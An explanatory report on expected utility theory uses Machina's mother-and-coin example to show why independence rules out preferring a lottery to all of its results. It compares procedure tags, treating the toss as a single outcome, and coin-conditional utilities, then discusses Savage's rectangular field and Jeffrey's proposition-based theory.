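# Writing coin tosses into utility functions: making lotteries acceptable to expected-utility maximisers

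## Why does an expected-utility maximiser never prefer a coin toss to both of its results?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and much of philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses under uncertainty. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest sum. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory an axiomatic basis in 1944. At first sight, the theory does not fit an ordinary preference. People who must give a single thing to one of several claimants often prefer drawing lots to giving it to any particular claimant, but an agent that maximises expected utility cannot rank a lottery above all of its possible results. Some philosophers and economists respond by including the lottery itself in the description of each outcome, while others object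 to the drawbacks of doing so.

The best-known form of the problem comes from the economist Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989), in which a mother has two children and one indivisible treat. In the version in Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the children are Abbie and Ben, and the mother can give the treat to Abbie, give it to Ben, or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. To make the options easy to compare, suppose that she tosses the coin whichever option she takes, but that the result matters only if she takes the third.

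| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | Abbie gets it | Abbie gets it |
| Give the treat to Ben | Ben gets it | Ben gets it |
| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets it | Ben gets it |

She would rather let the coin decide who gets the treat than give it to Abbie or Ben herself. Without the coin, she would prefer to give it to Ben.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utilities

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything the agent cares about. For the moment the mother has two of them, "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat". A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The toss is the lottery that gives each of her two outcomes probability ½, and handing the treat straight to Ben also counts as a lottery, a trivial one in which a single outcome has probability 1. If a lottery L yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁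 to pₙ, and u is the agent's utility function, then the expected utility of L is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

The utilities come from the agent's preferences between lotteries. We can add a third outcome, in which the treat goes to waste, and give it utility 0, with utility 10 for Ben's getting the treat. These two numbers are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, but once they are chosen, the mother's preferences determine the utility of Abbie's getting the treat. If the mother is indifferent between Abbie's getting it for certain and a lottery with a 90 per cent chance that Ben gets it and a 10 per cent chance that it goes to waste, then Abbie's getting it must have utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

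According to *Why you must maximize expected utility* (Benja, 2012), these numbers represent which trade-offs between probabilities the agent will accept, and should not be read as amounts of happiness or goodness. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

So far the agent's utilities might look like an assumption about psychology. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that they need not be. They started from preferences between lotteries and proved that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function, if and only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. The list in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has five:

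- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes P at least as well as Q, and Q at least as well as R, likes P at least as well as R.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q, then mixing in a small enough chance of some third thing, however bad or good, does not reverse the preference.
- Reduction: a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is worth the same as the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.
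- Independence, which needs more explanation because it is the axiom that the mother's preference breaks.

The continuity axiom requires someone who prefers 50 dollars to 40 to accept some tiny probability of dying today to get the 50. This is less harsh than it sounds. As Benja points out, people who drive an extra mile to save 10 dollars accept such a deal.

The independence axiom concerns mixtures. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker (2004), in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, define the mixture pP + (1 − p)R as the lottery that gives each outcome p times its probability under P plus (1 − p) times its probability under R. Write P ≽ Q for "the agent likes P at least as well as Q". Then, for all lotteries P, Q and R and every p above 0 and up to 1:

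P ≽ Q if and only if pP + (1 − p)R ≽ pQ + (1 − p)R.

If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still prefers the first when each is mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

The mother's utilities are again 10 for Ben, 9 for Abbie and 0 for waste. Suppose there is no coin, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the dog eats the treat before either child can have it. Choosing Ben now has expected utility 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and choosing Abbie has 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 0 = 6.3. The dog makes both options worse and narrows the gap between them from 1 to 0.7, but it cannot reverse their order, because both options carry the same 30 per cent chance of waste.

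Benja's argument for accepting this uses a bet that may fall through. A person can bet on heads, which pays 10,000 dollars if correct, or on tails, which pays 100 if correct. A wrong bet pays 1. There is a 3 per cent chance that the organiser has left, in which case the person gets a book instead, whichever way they bet. Betting on heads is better if the game goes ahead and no worse if it doesn't, so it is better overall. The reasoning is hard to resist here, but it assumes that the value of what happens in one case doesn't depend on what might have happened in the other. The book, for example, is worth the same whatever might have happened had the organiser stayed. Someone who cares about fairness may well deny that this assumption holds for the mother's coin, since what makes it acceptable for Ben to get the treat on tails is that Abbie would have got it on heads.

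### The proof

Let M be the largest of the utilities u(x₁) to u(xₙ). Replacing every utility in the formula for expected utility by M can only raise the sum, or leave it as it was. So

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≤ p₁M + … + pₙM = M,

where the last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1. The expected utility of a lottery is a weighted average of the utilities of its results, and an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. The two sides are equal only if every result with a probability above zero has utility M. (By the same reasoning a lottery cannot be worse than all of its results.)

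Let a be the mother's utility if Abbie gets the treat, and b her utility if Ben gets it. The toss has an expected utility of ½a + ½b. If she prefers the toss to giving the treat to Abbie, then ½a + ½b > a, so b > a. If she also prefers the toss to giving it to Ben, then ½a + ½b > b, so a > b. These inequalities cannot both hold, however fond she is of either child and however much she cares about treats.

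One can reach the same result without mentioning utilities at all. By completeness the mother likes one of the two direct gifts at least as well as the other. Say it is Ben's, so that B ≽ A. Mix each side half and half with B. Independence then gives

½B + ½B ≽ ½A + ½B.

The left side is Ben getting the treat, and the right side is the toss, so she likes giving it to Ben at least as well as tossing. If she instead liked giving it to Abbie at least as well as giving it to Ben, the same step would work with the names exchanged. This shorter proof shows that a mother who strictly prefers the toss, ranking it above both of its results, violates the independence axiom, so long as her outcomes are the two in the table.

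The theory does permit indifference. If a = b = 10, the toss is also worth 10, and a mother who maximises expected utility may toss a coin if she likes. But suppose Abbie would say thank you a little more nicely, which raises a to 10.01. Giving the treat to Abbie is now worth 10.01 and the toss 10.005, so the mother must give Abbie the treat without tossing. A mother who really wants the coin to decide would still toss it despite such a small difference.

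An indifferent mother also has no reason to insist that the coin be fair. With a = b = 10, a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 yields 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 10, the same as a fair coin or no coin. What produces the probabilities doesn't matter either. In Benja's example, a parent with one old car and two children could choose between them by asking their dotty former kindergarten teacher who had behaved better, with either child equally likely to be named. Most parents would not be indifferent between the teacher and the coin, but the theory requires them to be, even without independence, because it ranks options only by the probabilities they give to outcomes. Someone who defends the mother's preference for a coin toss by giving up only independence therefore still can't allow a parent to prefer the coin to the teacher.

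Indifference seems right when nothing like fairness is at stake. A commenter on Benja's essay imagines someone collecting shells on a beach who has room for one more and sees two equally nice ones. The collector has no reason to toss a coin rather than pick up the one on the left. When the choice is between two children, there plainly is a reason to toss a coin, and it has to come from something that the descriptions "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" leave out.

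### Risk-seeking over money is something else

Some expected-utility maximisers like gambles, in a sense, but none of them prefers a coin toss to both of its results, as the mother does.

The utility of money need not be proportional to the amount. Usually each further pound adds less utility than the one before, so the graph of utility against money is concave. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has an example with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for £100 and 4 for £1000. A lottery with an 80 per cent chance of nothing and a 20 per cent chance of £1000 pays £200 on average, but its expected utility is 0.8, so the agent would rather have £100 for certain. Economists call such an agent risk-averse.

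The curve can also bend the other way. If an agent's utility for m dollars is u(m) = m², each dollar adds more utility than the last. A fair coin toss for 0 or 2 dollars then has expected utility ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. One dollar for certain has utility 1, so the agent prefers the toss. Two dollars for certain has utility 4, so the agent prefers the two dollars to the toss.

The first of these comparisons is consistent with the proof above, because one dollar is the average payout of the toss, not one of its possible results. An agent with a convex utility function prefers some lotteries to their average payout in money, but the proof compares a lottery with its possible results, and curvature makes no difference to that comparison. In an online argument about whether two agents with different goals could merge into one, a commenter offered this bet as a counterexample and was correctly told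 that the agent would still rather have the 2 dollars outright. Convexity would not help the mother anyway, because she has only two outcomes, with no half-treat between them, so her utility function has no curvature.

Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959) distinguish "love of risk" from "love of danger" in a footnote to *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*. Economists of the time used "love of risk" for an investor's preference for the more variable of two investments with the same average return. This preference is compatible with maximising expected utility. "Love of danger" was their term for preferring a high probability of an undesirable outcome to a low one, for instance by playing Russian roulette, and such behaviour refutes the theory. The mother's preferences conflict with the theory in the same way, because she would rather Ben got the treat than Abbie,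 yet she prefers a one-half chance that Abbie gets it to no chance. Nobody thinks her reckless, which suggests that the problem is how the table describes what she cares about.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their theory disregards the utility or disutility of the act of gambling itself. Royden and colleagues quote their remark that "concepts like a 'specific utility of gambling' cannot be formulated free of contradiction" at that level of the theory. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) held that they had made this omission very clear, and complained that later readers paid too little attention to it.

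Diecidue and colleagues argue that adding any bonus for gambling to the expected utility almost unavoidably violates something more basic than independence, either transitivity or stochastic dominance (the principle that making a lottery's prizes better should not make the lottery worse). For example, an agent that values money at its face value and adds 1 whenever the option is a gamble violates dominance. It scores a toss for 9.40 or 9.60 dollars at 9.50 + 1 = 10.50, so it takes the toss over 10 dollars for certain, although it will end up with less money however the coin lands.

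That leaves two main ways to allow for the mother's preference for a coin toss. One is to drop the independence axiom and rank lotteries by some other rule. Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, put the number of such models well into double figures. The other is to keep the axioms and redefine the outcomes, so that "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and "Ben gets the treat because his mother picked him" count as different outcomes and may have different utilities. This report is about the second way.

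## How is a coin toss written into the outcomes?

Economists discussed this preference in the context of social choice before they discussed the example of the mother. In 1955 John Harsanyi defended a form of utilitarianism. He assumed that a society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as its members' preferences do, and that the society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. It follows that the society ranks options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that such a society would have to be indifferent between a sure benefit for one person and an even chance of it for each of two.

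### Diamond's coin and Machina's mother

In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, from *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, a decision-maker can give some good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie, or toss a fair coin to decide. The two would benefit equally and are equally deserving. If having the good is worth 1 to either of them and missing out is worth 0, their utilities sum to 1 whoever gets it. The toss therefore also has an expected sum of 1, and Harsanyi's society is indifferent between all three options. Many people would toss the coin, because only the toss gives both a chance.

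| | Heads | Tails | Robbie's chance, Bobbie's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to Robbie | Robbie has it | Robbie has it | 1, 0 |
| Give it to Bobbie | Bobbie has it | Bobbie has it | 0, 1 |
| Toss the coin | Bobbie has it | Robbie has it | ½, ½ |

The case also threatens a principle weaker than independence, which Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance: if two options have equally good outcomes however the coin lands, the options are equally good. The outcomes under "Heads" and "Tails" are all equally good, so State Dominance requires indifference between the three rows. But the rows differ in the last column, and that difference matters. As Bradley and Stefánsson argue, someone can be indifferent about who gets the good and still care how the chances of getting it are shared out.

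*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways to build a concern for equality into a decision rule. Let W be a function that favours equal pairs of utilities. An ex ante rule works out each person's expected utility and then applies W, while an ex post rule applies W to each possible result and then takes the average. Suppose W multiplies the two utilities. Giving the good to Robbie scores 1 × 0 = 0 on both rules. The toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼ on the ex ante rule but 0 on the ex post rule, because one of the two people has nothing however the coin lands. Diamond's preference fits the ex ante rule, but that rule is not linear in the probabilities, so it violates independence.

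Fairness can also matter to someone who looks only at how things turned out. In Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015), a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal need and an equal right to treatment. The patient who doesn't get the kidney dies. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that most of us would find this death less bad if we learned that a fair lottery had decided who got the kidney, since the patient who died had at least had a chance. We would be judging a death that had already happened, and counting the lottery as part of what happened.

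Machina moved the problem from politics to a single person, a mother who doesn't mind which of her children gets a treat. (The utilities of 10 for Ben and 9 for Abbie were a variation, and from here on the children are equal.) She still strictly prefers the toss to giving the treat to either child, so the difficulty can't lie only in how Harsanyi added up different people's utilities. The example became so well known that *Subjective Probability Without Monotonicity* (Grant, 1995) has "Machina's Mom" in its subtitle. Grant described agents who assign consistent probabilities to events although their preferences between lotteries violate independence. On his account, the mother can have perfectly sensible beliefs about the coin, and she disagrees with the theory about how to value lotteries.

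Those who want to keep independence change the outcomes instead. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) criticises this strategy but shows that it applies well beyond coin tosses. One example comes from the economist Amartya Sen. Offered three slices of cake, a polite person takes the middle one, but if only the two smaller slices are on the plate, the same person takes the smallest. Removing the largest slice seems to have reversed the person's choice between the other two. But if the outcomes are "the largest slice on offer", "the second-largest slice on offer" and so on, the person chose the second-largest both times. According to Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, philosophers commonly answer counterexamples to expected utility theory in this way, but hardly anyone else does.

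For the mother there are at least three such redescriptions, and all of them satisfy independence for the same reason. Whatever the new outcomes are, once they have utilities, the expected utility of a mixture is the mixture of the expected utilities:

EU(pP + (1 − p)R) = p·EU(P) + (1 − p)·EU(R).

Subtract the same expression with Q in place of P, and the terms in R cancel:

EU(pP + (1 − p)R) − EU(pQ + (1 − p)R) = p·(EU(P) − EU(Q)).

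Since p is above zero, the two mixtures rank in the same order as P and Q, as independence requires. In each case, we need to check whether the mother still prefers the toss and what has happened to the proof that this preference was inconsistent.

### A tag for the procedure

*Procedure tags* are the most familiar redescription, and people new to the problem often think of them unprompted. In *VNM expected utility theory*, a post on the online rationality forum LessWrong, a parent has one car to give to a son or a daughter and would like a coin to decide. The post suggests that the parent's outcomes should include "the son gets the car based on a coin toss" and the same for the daughter, each slightly better than the version without the toss. A reader proposed utilities of 10.1 if either child gets the car after a coin toss and 10 if either gets it by the parent's arbitrary decision, and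 thought this an elegant enough way to express the value of fairness.

Suppose the mother values a child getting the treat at 1 if she simply hands it over and at 1.1 if the child gets it after a fair toss. Wasting the treat is still worth 0.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | Abbie gets it, no toss involved: 1 | Abbie gets it, no toss involved: 1 | 1 |
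| Give the treat to Ben | Ben gets it, no toss involved: 1 | Ben gets it, no toss involved: 1 | 1 |
| Let the coin decide | Abbie gets it after a fair toss: 1.1 | Ben gets it after a fair toss: 1.1 | 1.1 |

("No toss involved" means that the toss played no part in the choice, since she tosses the coin in every row.)

The earlier proof treated the toss as a half-and-half mixture of "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it", but this no longer holds. The toss is now a mixture of the two tagged outcomes and is worth 1.1, while a half-and-half mixture of the untagged outcomes is worth 1, the same as each of them, as independence requires. Mixing in a third outcome preserves the mother's preference for the toss. With a 30 per cent chance that the dog eats the treat first, the toss is worth 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 and a direct gift is worth 0.7. The toss also no longer ranks above all its possible results, because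 each of them is worth 1.1 and the direct gifts, which the mother ranks lower, are not among them.

On this encoding, she wants the child who gets the treat to have got it fairly. Bradley and Stefánsson quote the economist Paul Samuelson defending the assumption behind independence, that what would have happened on heads has no bearing on the value of what happens on tails. She can accept even this assumption, because the tag makes Abbie's having had a chance part of what happens on tails.

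The utility of 1.1 also determines how much risk the mother would accept to hold a fair toss. Suppose fetching the coin gives the dog a chance q of eating the treat. She still prefers the toss if (1 − q) × 1.1 > 1, which means q must be below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If having no car has a utility of 0, the parent with utilities of 10.1 and 10 would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent.

*VNM expected utility theory* also describes a parent who needs no tags. She treats the coin as a tie-breaker. She would toss it if she gave up nothing by doing so, but not if it meant a 2 per cent chance that neither child gets the car. The post interprets the theory's "indifference" as having no preference strong enough to take such a risk for, so this parent counts as indifferent and is consistent with the theory. The mother with the tagged outcomes would accept the 2 per cent chance, since 0.98 ×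 1.1 = 1.078, which is more than 1. Only someone who would give up something for the toss, however little, needs a tag.

### The toss as a single outcome

The coin toss can also be treated as a single outcome, without dividing it into its possible results. A commenter in another LessWrong discussion wrote that it is permissible to assign more utility to flipping a coin between A and B than to selecting either, because the outcome is then "Flip a coin and allow the coin to decide". In the mother's case, the toss becomes a third outcome alongside the two direct gifts.

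| | What happens, as the mother describes it | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | Abbie gets it | 1 |
| Give the treat to Ben | Ben gets it | 1 |
| Let the coin decide | The coin decides | 1.1 |

"The coin decides" is a single certain outcome, so choosing it is a trivial lottery with an expected utility of 1.1. If the dog may eat the treat, the expected utilities are again 0.77 for the coin and 0.7 for giving the treat to one child. A half-and-half lottery between "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" still exists in the theory and is worth 1, but the axioms don't connect it with the outcome "the coin decides". The mother no longer prefers a lottery to its results, because the coin toss she prefers is formally an outcome.

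In this encoding, she cares about the act of letting a coin decide. The description leaves out her reason, which could be that the toss is fair, that it saves her from choosing, or that she enjoys watching coins land. It also leaves out how happy she would be with each result. Someone in the same discussion replied that the proposal might work if "I flipped a coin and got A" counts as better than A, but this turns the single outcome back into tagged ones.

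The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory makes the connection exact. In it, an agent assigns utilities to propositions of every kind, including propositions about what the agent does, so "the mother lets the coin decide" has a utility like anything else. But that utility can't float free of the results. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, it must equal the average of the utilities of the ways in which the proposition could come true, weighted by their probabilities. Let h be the utility of "she lets the coin decide and it lands heads", and t the utility of "she lets the coin decide and it lands tails". Then

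½h + ½t = 1.1, so h + t = 2.2.

The utilities of heads and tails might both be 1.1, as with the procedure tag, or they might be 1.2 and 1, for a mother who values the toss but secretly hopes it favours Abbie. Whatever they are, at least one must be 1.1 or more. So for an agent who follows Jeffrey's theory, treating the toss as an outcome is shorthand for some assignment of utilities to its results and cannot replace it. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the outcome has no parts, so the question of what utilities heads and tails have separately doesn't arise.

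### Utilities that depend on how the coin landed

The mother could also value the same result differently depending on how the coin lands. With such a *coin-conditional utility*, Abbie getting the treat is worth 1 on heads and 0 on tails, and Ben getting it is worth 0 on heads and 1 on tails. She tosses the coin whichever option she takes, so it always shows heads or tails. The table has a fourth row for a mother who does the opposite of what the coin indicates.

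| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the treat to Abbie | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Give the treat to Ben | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Follow the coin | 1 (Abbie) | 1 (Ben) | 1 |
| Do the opposite | 0 (Ben) | 0 (Abbie) | 0 |

Bradley and Stefánsson point out that in Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, which uses agents' own subjective probabilities, the utility of an outcome must not depend on the circumstances in which it comes about. The same outcome therefore cannot have two utilities, but writing the coin's result into the outcome turns it into two different outcomes. The mother then has four outcomes apart from waste: "Abbie gets it and the coin shows heads", worth 1; "Abbie gets it and the coin shows tails", worth 0; and the corresponding pair for Ben.

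Over these outcomes, independence entails the preference that it ruled out over the original ones. Giving the treat to Abbie is a half-and-half mixture of "Abbie, heads" and "Abbie, tails". Following the coin is a half-and-half mixture of "Abbie, heads" and "Ben, tails". The two mixtures share "Abbie, heads", and she prefers "Ben, tails" to "Abbie, tails", so independence requires her to prefer following the coin to giving the treat to Abbie. The same argument with heads and tails exchanged shows that she must also prefer following the coin to giving the treat to Ben.

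But this encoding changes the meaning of the mother's preference, because she now wants the result to match the coin. If the coin shows heads, she wants Abbie to have the treat, and Ben getting it is as bad as the dog getting it. She would be as happy to follow a loaded coin as a fair one, since following either is worth 1. A person might have such preferences for reasons other than the one Diamond had in mind. She might have promised the children "heads for Abbie, tails for Ben", so that ignoring the coin would break her word, or she might take the coin for an omen.

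Utilities of 1 and 0 make the mother's preferences look stranger than they need to be. If a match is worth 1.1 and a mismatch 0.9, each direct gift is worth ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1, and following the coin is worth 1.1. The other two encodings give the same values. An observer who saw the mother choose only among her three original options, even with various chances of waste mixed in, could therefore not tell which of the three sets of outcomes she had in mind.

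### Replacing the coin with a die

The observer needs to offer the mother a new option. Suppose a die is lying on the table, and she could roll it and give the treat to Abbie if it lands on an odd number or to Ben if it lands on an even one. She still tosses the coin, but the result doesn't affect who gets the treat.

With a procedure tag, the answer depends on how one reads "after a fair toss". The tag was introduced to mark a fair procedure. If it is read that way, it also applies to rolling the die, and the die is worth 1.1. A mother who took "toss" to mean only a coin toss would care about more than fairness.

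If the toss is an outcome, then "the die decides" is a separate outcome, and the mother's utility for "the coin decides" doesn't determine her utility for it. Someone has to ask her about the die as well. She will presumably give it 1.1 if she wants to be fair, but she may give it 1 if she just likes coins.

Oddly, a mother with a coin-conditional utility gains nothing by using the die to choose who gets the treat, even though the die is as fair as the coin. The die and the coin land independently, so the four combinations of child and coin result are equally likely. Two are matches and two are mismatches, which gives the die an expected utility of ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 1, the same as giving the treat directly to Abbie. With utilities of 1 and 0, the die's expected utility is 0.5, again the same as a direct gift.

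Two more options further distinguish the encodings. The mother could reverse the rule before tossing the coin, so that Ben gets the treat on heads and Abbie on tails, or she could ask the kindergarten teacher, who is equally likely to name either child. In the table, the coin-conditional utilities are 1.1 for a match and 0.9 for a mismatch, and the teacher's answer is independent of the coin.

| | Procedure tag | Toss as outcome | Coin-conditional utility |
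|---|---|---|---|
| Direct gift to either child | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin, heads for Abbie | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Coin, heads for Ben | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Die, odd for Abbie | 1.1 | not yet fixed | 1 |
| The teacher names a child | 1 | not yet fixed | 1 |

Most parents who would toss a coin would presumably also accept the die, wouldn't care which child had heads, and wouldn't let the teacher decide. Only the procedure tag gives all of these answers without further instructions, because under it the mother counts the coin and the die as fair and the teacher as unfair, although the chances are the same. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem therefore doesn't cover her, since according to *VNM expected utility theory* its proof assumes that the source of the randomness doesn't matter to the agent.

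## Can "the son gets it after a fair toss" be an outcome like any other?

With a procedure tag, one of the mother's outcomes is "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss", where Ben is her son. The tables so far gave this outcome a utility of 1.1 with no explanation of where the number comes from. In expected utility theory, utilities have to come from preferences between options, but some of the options required for a tagged outcome cannot exist.

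### Options that contradict themselves

The mother's original utility for Abbie's getting the treat came from her indifference between that outcome for certain and a lottery over the other two outcomes. To measure "Ben gets it after a fair toss" in the same way, someone would have to offer her this outcome for certain. But Ben could lose a fair toss, so no one can guarantee both that the toss is fair and that he gets the treat.

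Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires the mother to have preferences about this offer and many others like it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the agent must have preferences over a set of lotteries that is closed under mixing, which means that any mixture of two lotteries in the set is also in the set. The set therefore includes a lottery with a 90 per cent chance that Ben gets the treat after a fair toss and a 10 per cent chance that Abbie does. The mother can't set up this lottery, because the tag "after a fair toss" means that the children had equal chances, so any lottery she can set up gives the two tagged outcomes the same probability.

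Her choices before the toss therefore can't settle what each tagged outcome is worth. Let v be her utility if Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss, and w her utility if Ben does. If each outcome has probability q, they add qv + qw = q(v + w) to the expected utility, so only the sum of v and w matters. If the toss is worth 1.1, v and w must again add up to 2.2, but one could even be 2.2 and the other 0.

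Savage's version of the theory has the same problem, though it arises differently. Baccelli and Mongin warn against conflating the two versions, because their options are different objects. A lottery attaches probabilities directly to outcomes, whereas Savage's options, which he calls acts, assign an outcome to each state of the world, such as "heads" or "tails". He assumes that the agent can rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including the *constant acts*, which yield the same outcome in every state.

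Savage uses such acts to find out what the agent believes. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than on tails, and the prize is worth the same either way, they must think heads more likely. The test works only if the same prize can be attached to either state. Gaifman and Liu, in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, call the assumption that every outcome has its constant act "highly problematic" and point out that Savage did not list it among his postulates.

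### The rectangular field

The economist and philosopher John Broome named the broader assumption, that the agent has preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, the *rectangular field assumption*. The field is the set of options the agent ranks. With two states, we can picture it as a grid, with the outcome on heads down the side and the outcome on tails along the top. The assumption is that every cell contains an option. The mother's three original outcomes (Abbie gets the treat, Ben gets it, it goes to waste) make a grid of nine cells, and she could carry out any of them. For instance, she could give the treat to Abbie on heads and throw it away on tails.

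With procedure tags there are five outcomes and 25 cells.

| On heads ↓ / on tails → | Abbie, no toss involved | Ben, no toss involved | Abbie, after a fair toss | Ben, after a fair toss | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbie, no toss involved | possible | – | – | – | – |
| Ben, no toss involved | – | possible | – | – | – |
| Abbie, after a fair toss | – | – | – | possible | – |
| Ben, after a fair toss | – | – | possible | – | – |
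| Waste | – | – | – | – | possible |

The other 20 cells contradict themselves. In the second cell of the top row, Abbie gets the treat on heads and Ben gets it on tails, yet the toss plays no part in who gets it. In the last cell of the third row, Abbie wins a fair toss on heads and the treat goes to waste on tails, so Ben never had a chance and the toss wasn't fair. (Savage's full theory needs many more states than two, which only makes the grid bigger.)

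Coin-conditional utilities also need five outcomes if the outcomes include the coin's result. Only nine of the 25 cells are then possible, because "Abbie gets it and the coin shows heads", for example, can't happen on tails. Treating the toss as a single outcome avoids the problem. The mother can get "the coin decides" for certain by using the coin, or with a probability of one in six by first rolling a die to settle whether to use it. But this encoding leaves out what happens after the coin lands.

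The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example without coin tosses. Someone is choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend, and lemonade is better on hot days. Since Savage doesn't let utility vary with the state, the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". The rectangular field then includes an act that yields this outcome when the weather is cold. Making outcomes more detailed adds more of these nonsensical acts.

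The same conflict arises for the sure-thing principle, Savage's counterpart of the independence axiom. It requires an agent comparing two acts to ignore any state in which they have the same outcome. The mother can accept this only because her tags record what might have happened instead. But those tags also leave most of her grid empty, and without a full grid Savage's axioms no longer guarantee that she maximises expected utility. This is a good example of Baccelli and Mongin's complaint that redescriptions are often cut off from the methods and results of decision theory.

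Broome (1990) makes a related objection about causes in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. A gamble might give fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although a coin can't affect the weather. To rank this gamble, a person has to imagine that someone is offering it. That is strange but perhaps not impossible, since we can imagine a being who controls the weather and ties it to the coin. But even such a being couldn't make Ben certain to win a toss that he might lose.

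### Ranking the impossible options anyway

One response is to accept the impossible options as an idealisation. According to an article on Encyclopedia.com, also called *Decision Theory*, it is useful for theoretical purposes to assume that every outcome has a constant act, even if no one could perform it. The Stanford article cites Dreier (1996) for an argument that the nonsensical acts are not such an important problem.

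The mother can compare tagged outcomes without being offered them. She may be happier to learn that Ben won the treat in a fair toss than that his father handed it to him. This preference is not contradictory, and it belongs in the theory.

The difficulty is that she has to say what the outcome would be worth if it were certain. The closest thing she can imagine is probably a rigged toss, which is no fairer than giving Ben the treat directly, so she may value it at 1. If she says the same about Abbie, she values both certain options at 1 but the fair toss, a half-and-half mixture of them, at 1.1. This ranks a lottery above both of its results again, which violates independence. She can avoid this only by valuing the certain option as if Ben might have lost, while supposing that he can't lose. The theory then depends on her answer to a question that makes no sense as a question about what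 to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, some philosophers, including Joyce (1999), consider this the main problem with Savage's result.

She could instead wait until the coin has landed. If it lands tails, she can give Ben the treat for certain, and he will have got it after a toss he might have lost. If someone then made her a surprise offer for the treat, her answer would show what this outcome is worth to her after the toss, but she might have valued it differently before.

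We could also require fewer impossible options. The notes to the Stanford article cite Bradley (2007) for a theorem like Savage's that does without the rectangular field but requires more structure in the set of options, and Gaifman and Liu (2018) for one that needs only two constant acts. Two are much easier to find than one for every outcome. The mother could have ten pounds however the coin lands, or nothing however it lands, and neither option requires a child to be certain of winning a fair toss. Gaifman and Liu's theory covers fewer acts, but nobody could perform most of the acts it leaves out.

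### Ranking propositions

A more thorough solution is to change what the agent ranks. Jeffrey's theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, ranks propositions, which we can think of as sets of possible worlds. The agent combines two propositions by joining them with "or", and the result has the same kind of weighted average as the toss had earlier. If A and B cannot both be true, then

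U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

where P is the agent's probability function and U measures how desirable each proposition is. Both propositions keep the probabilities that the agent really gives them. Nobody has to imagine them mixed in some other proportion, which is what produced the impossible lotteries.

"Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a proposition like any other. If the mother thinks she is as likely to toss the coin as not, and nothing happens to the treat, the proposition's probability is ¼. Its utility doesn't depend on there being an option that would make it certain. "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss that he couldn't lose" is a contradiction, and the theory doesn't rank contradictions.

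Jeffrey's theory also has no ultimate outcomes. Broome takes one of Savage's examples, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so the value of the swim already depends on how likely these events are. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be divided further in this way. Since nothing in the theory is an outcome in Savage's sense, a tagged outcome is no more suspicious than any other. Bradley and Stefánsson, who build on Jeffrey's theory to treat the kidney lottery, add that a proposition's desirability is the same however one divides it.

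The theory replaces independence with an axiom called averaging. If the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" must rank between them, and if the agent is indifferent, all three must rank equally. So the toss must rank between "the coin decides and Abbie wins" and "the coin decides and Ben wins". It need not rank between the two direct gifts, because giving Ben the treat directly is not a way of letting the coin decide, so the mother can prefer the toss to both gifts.

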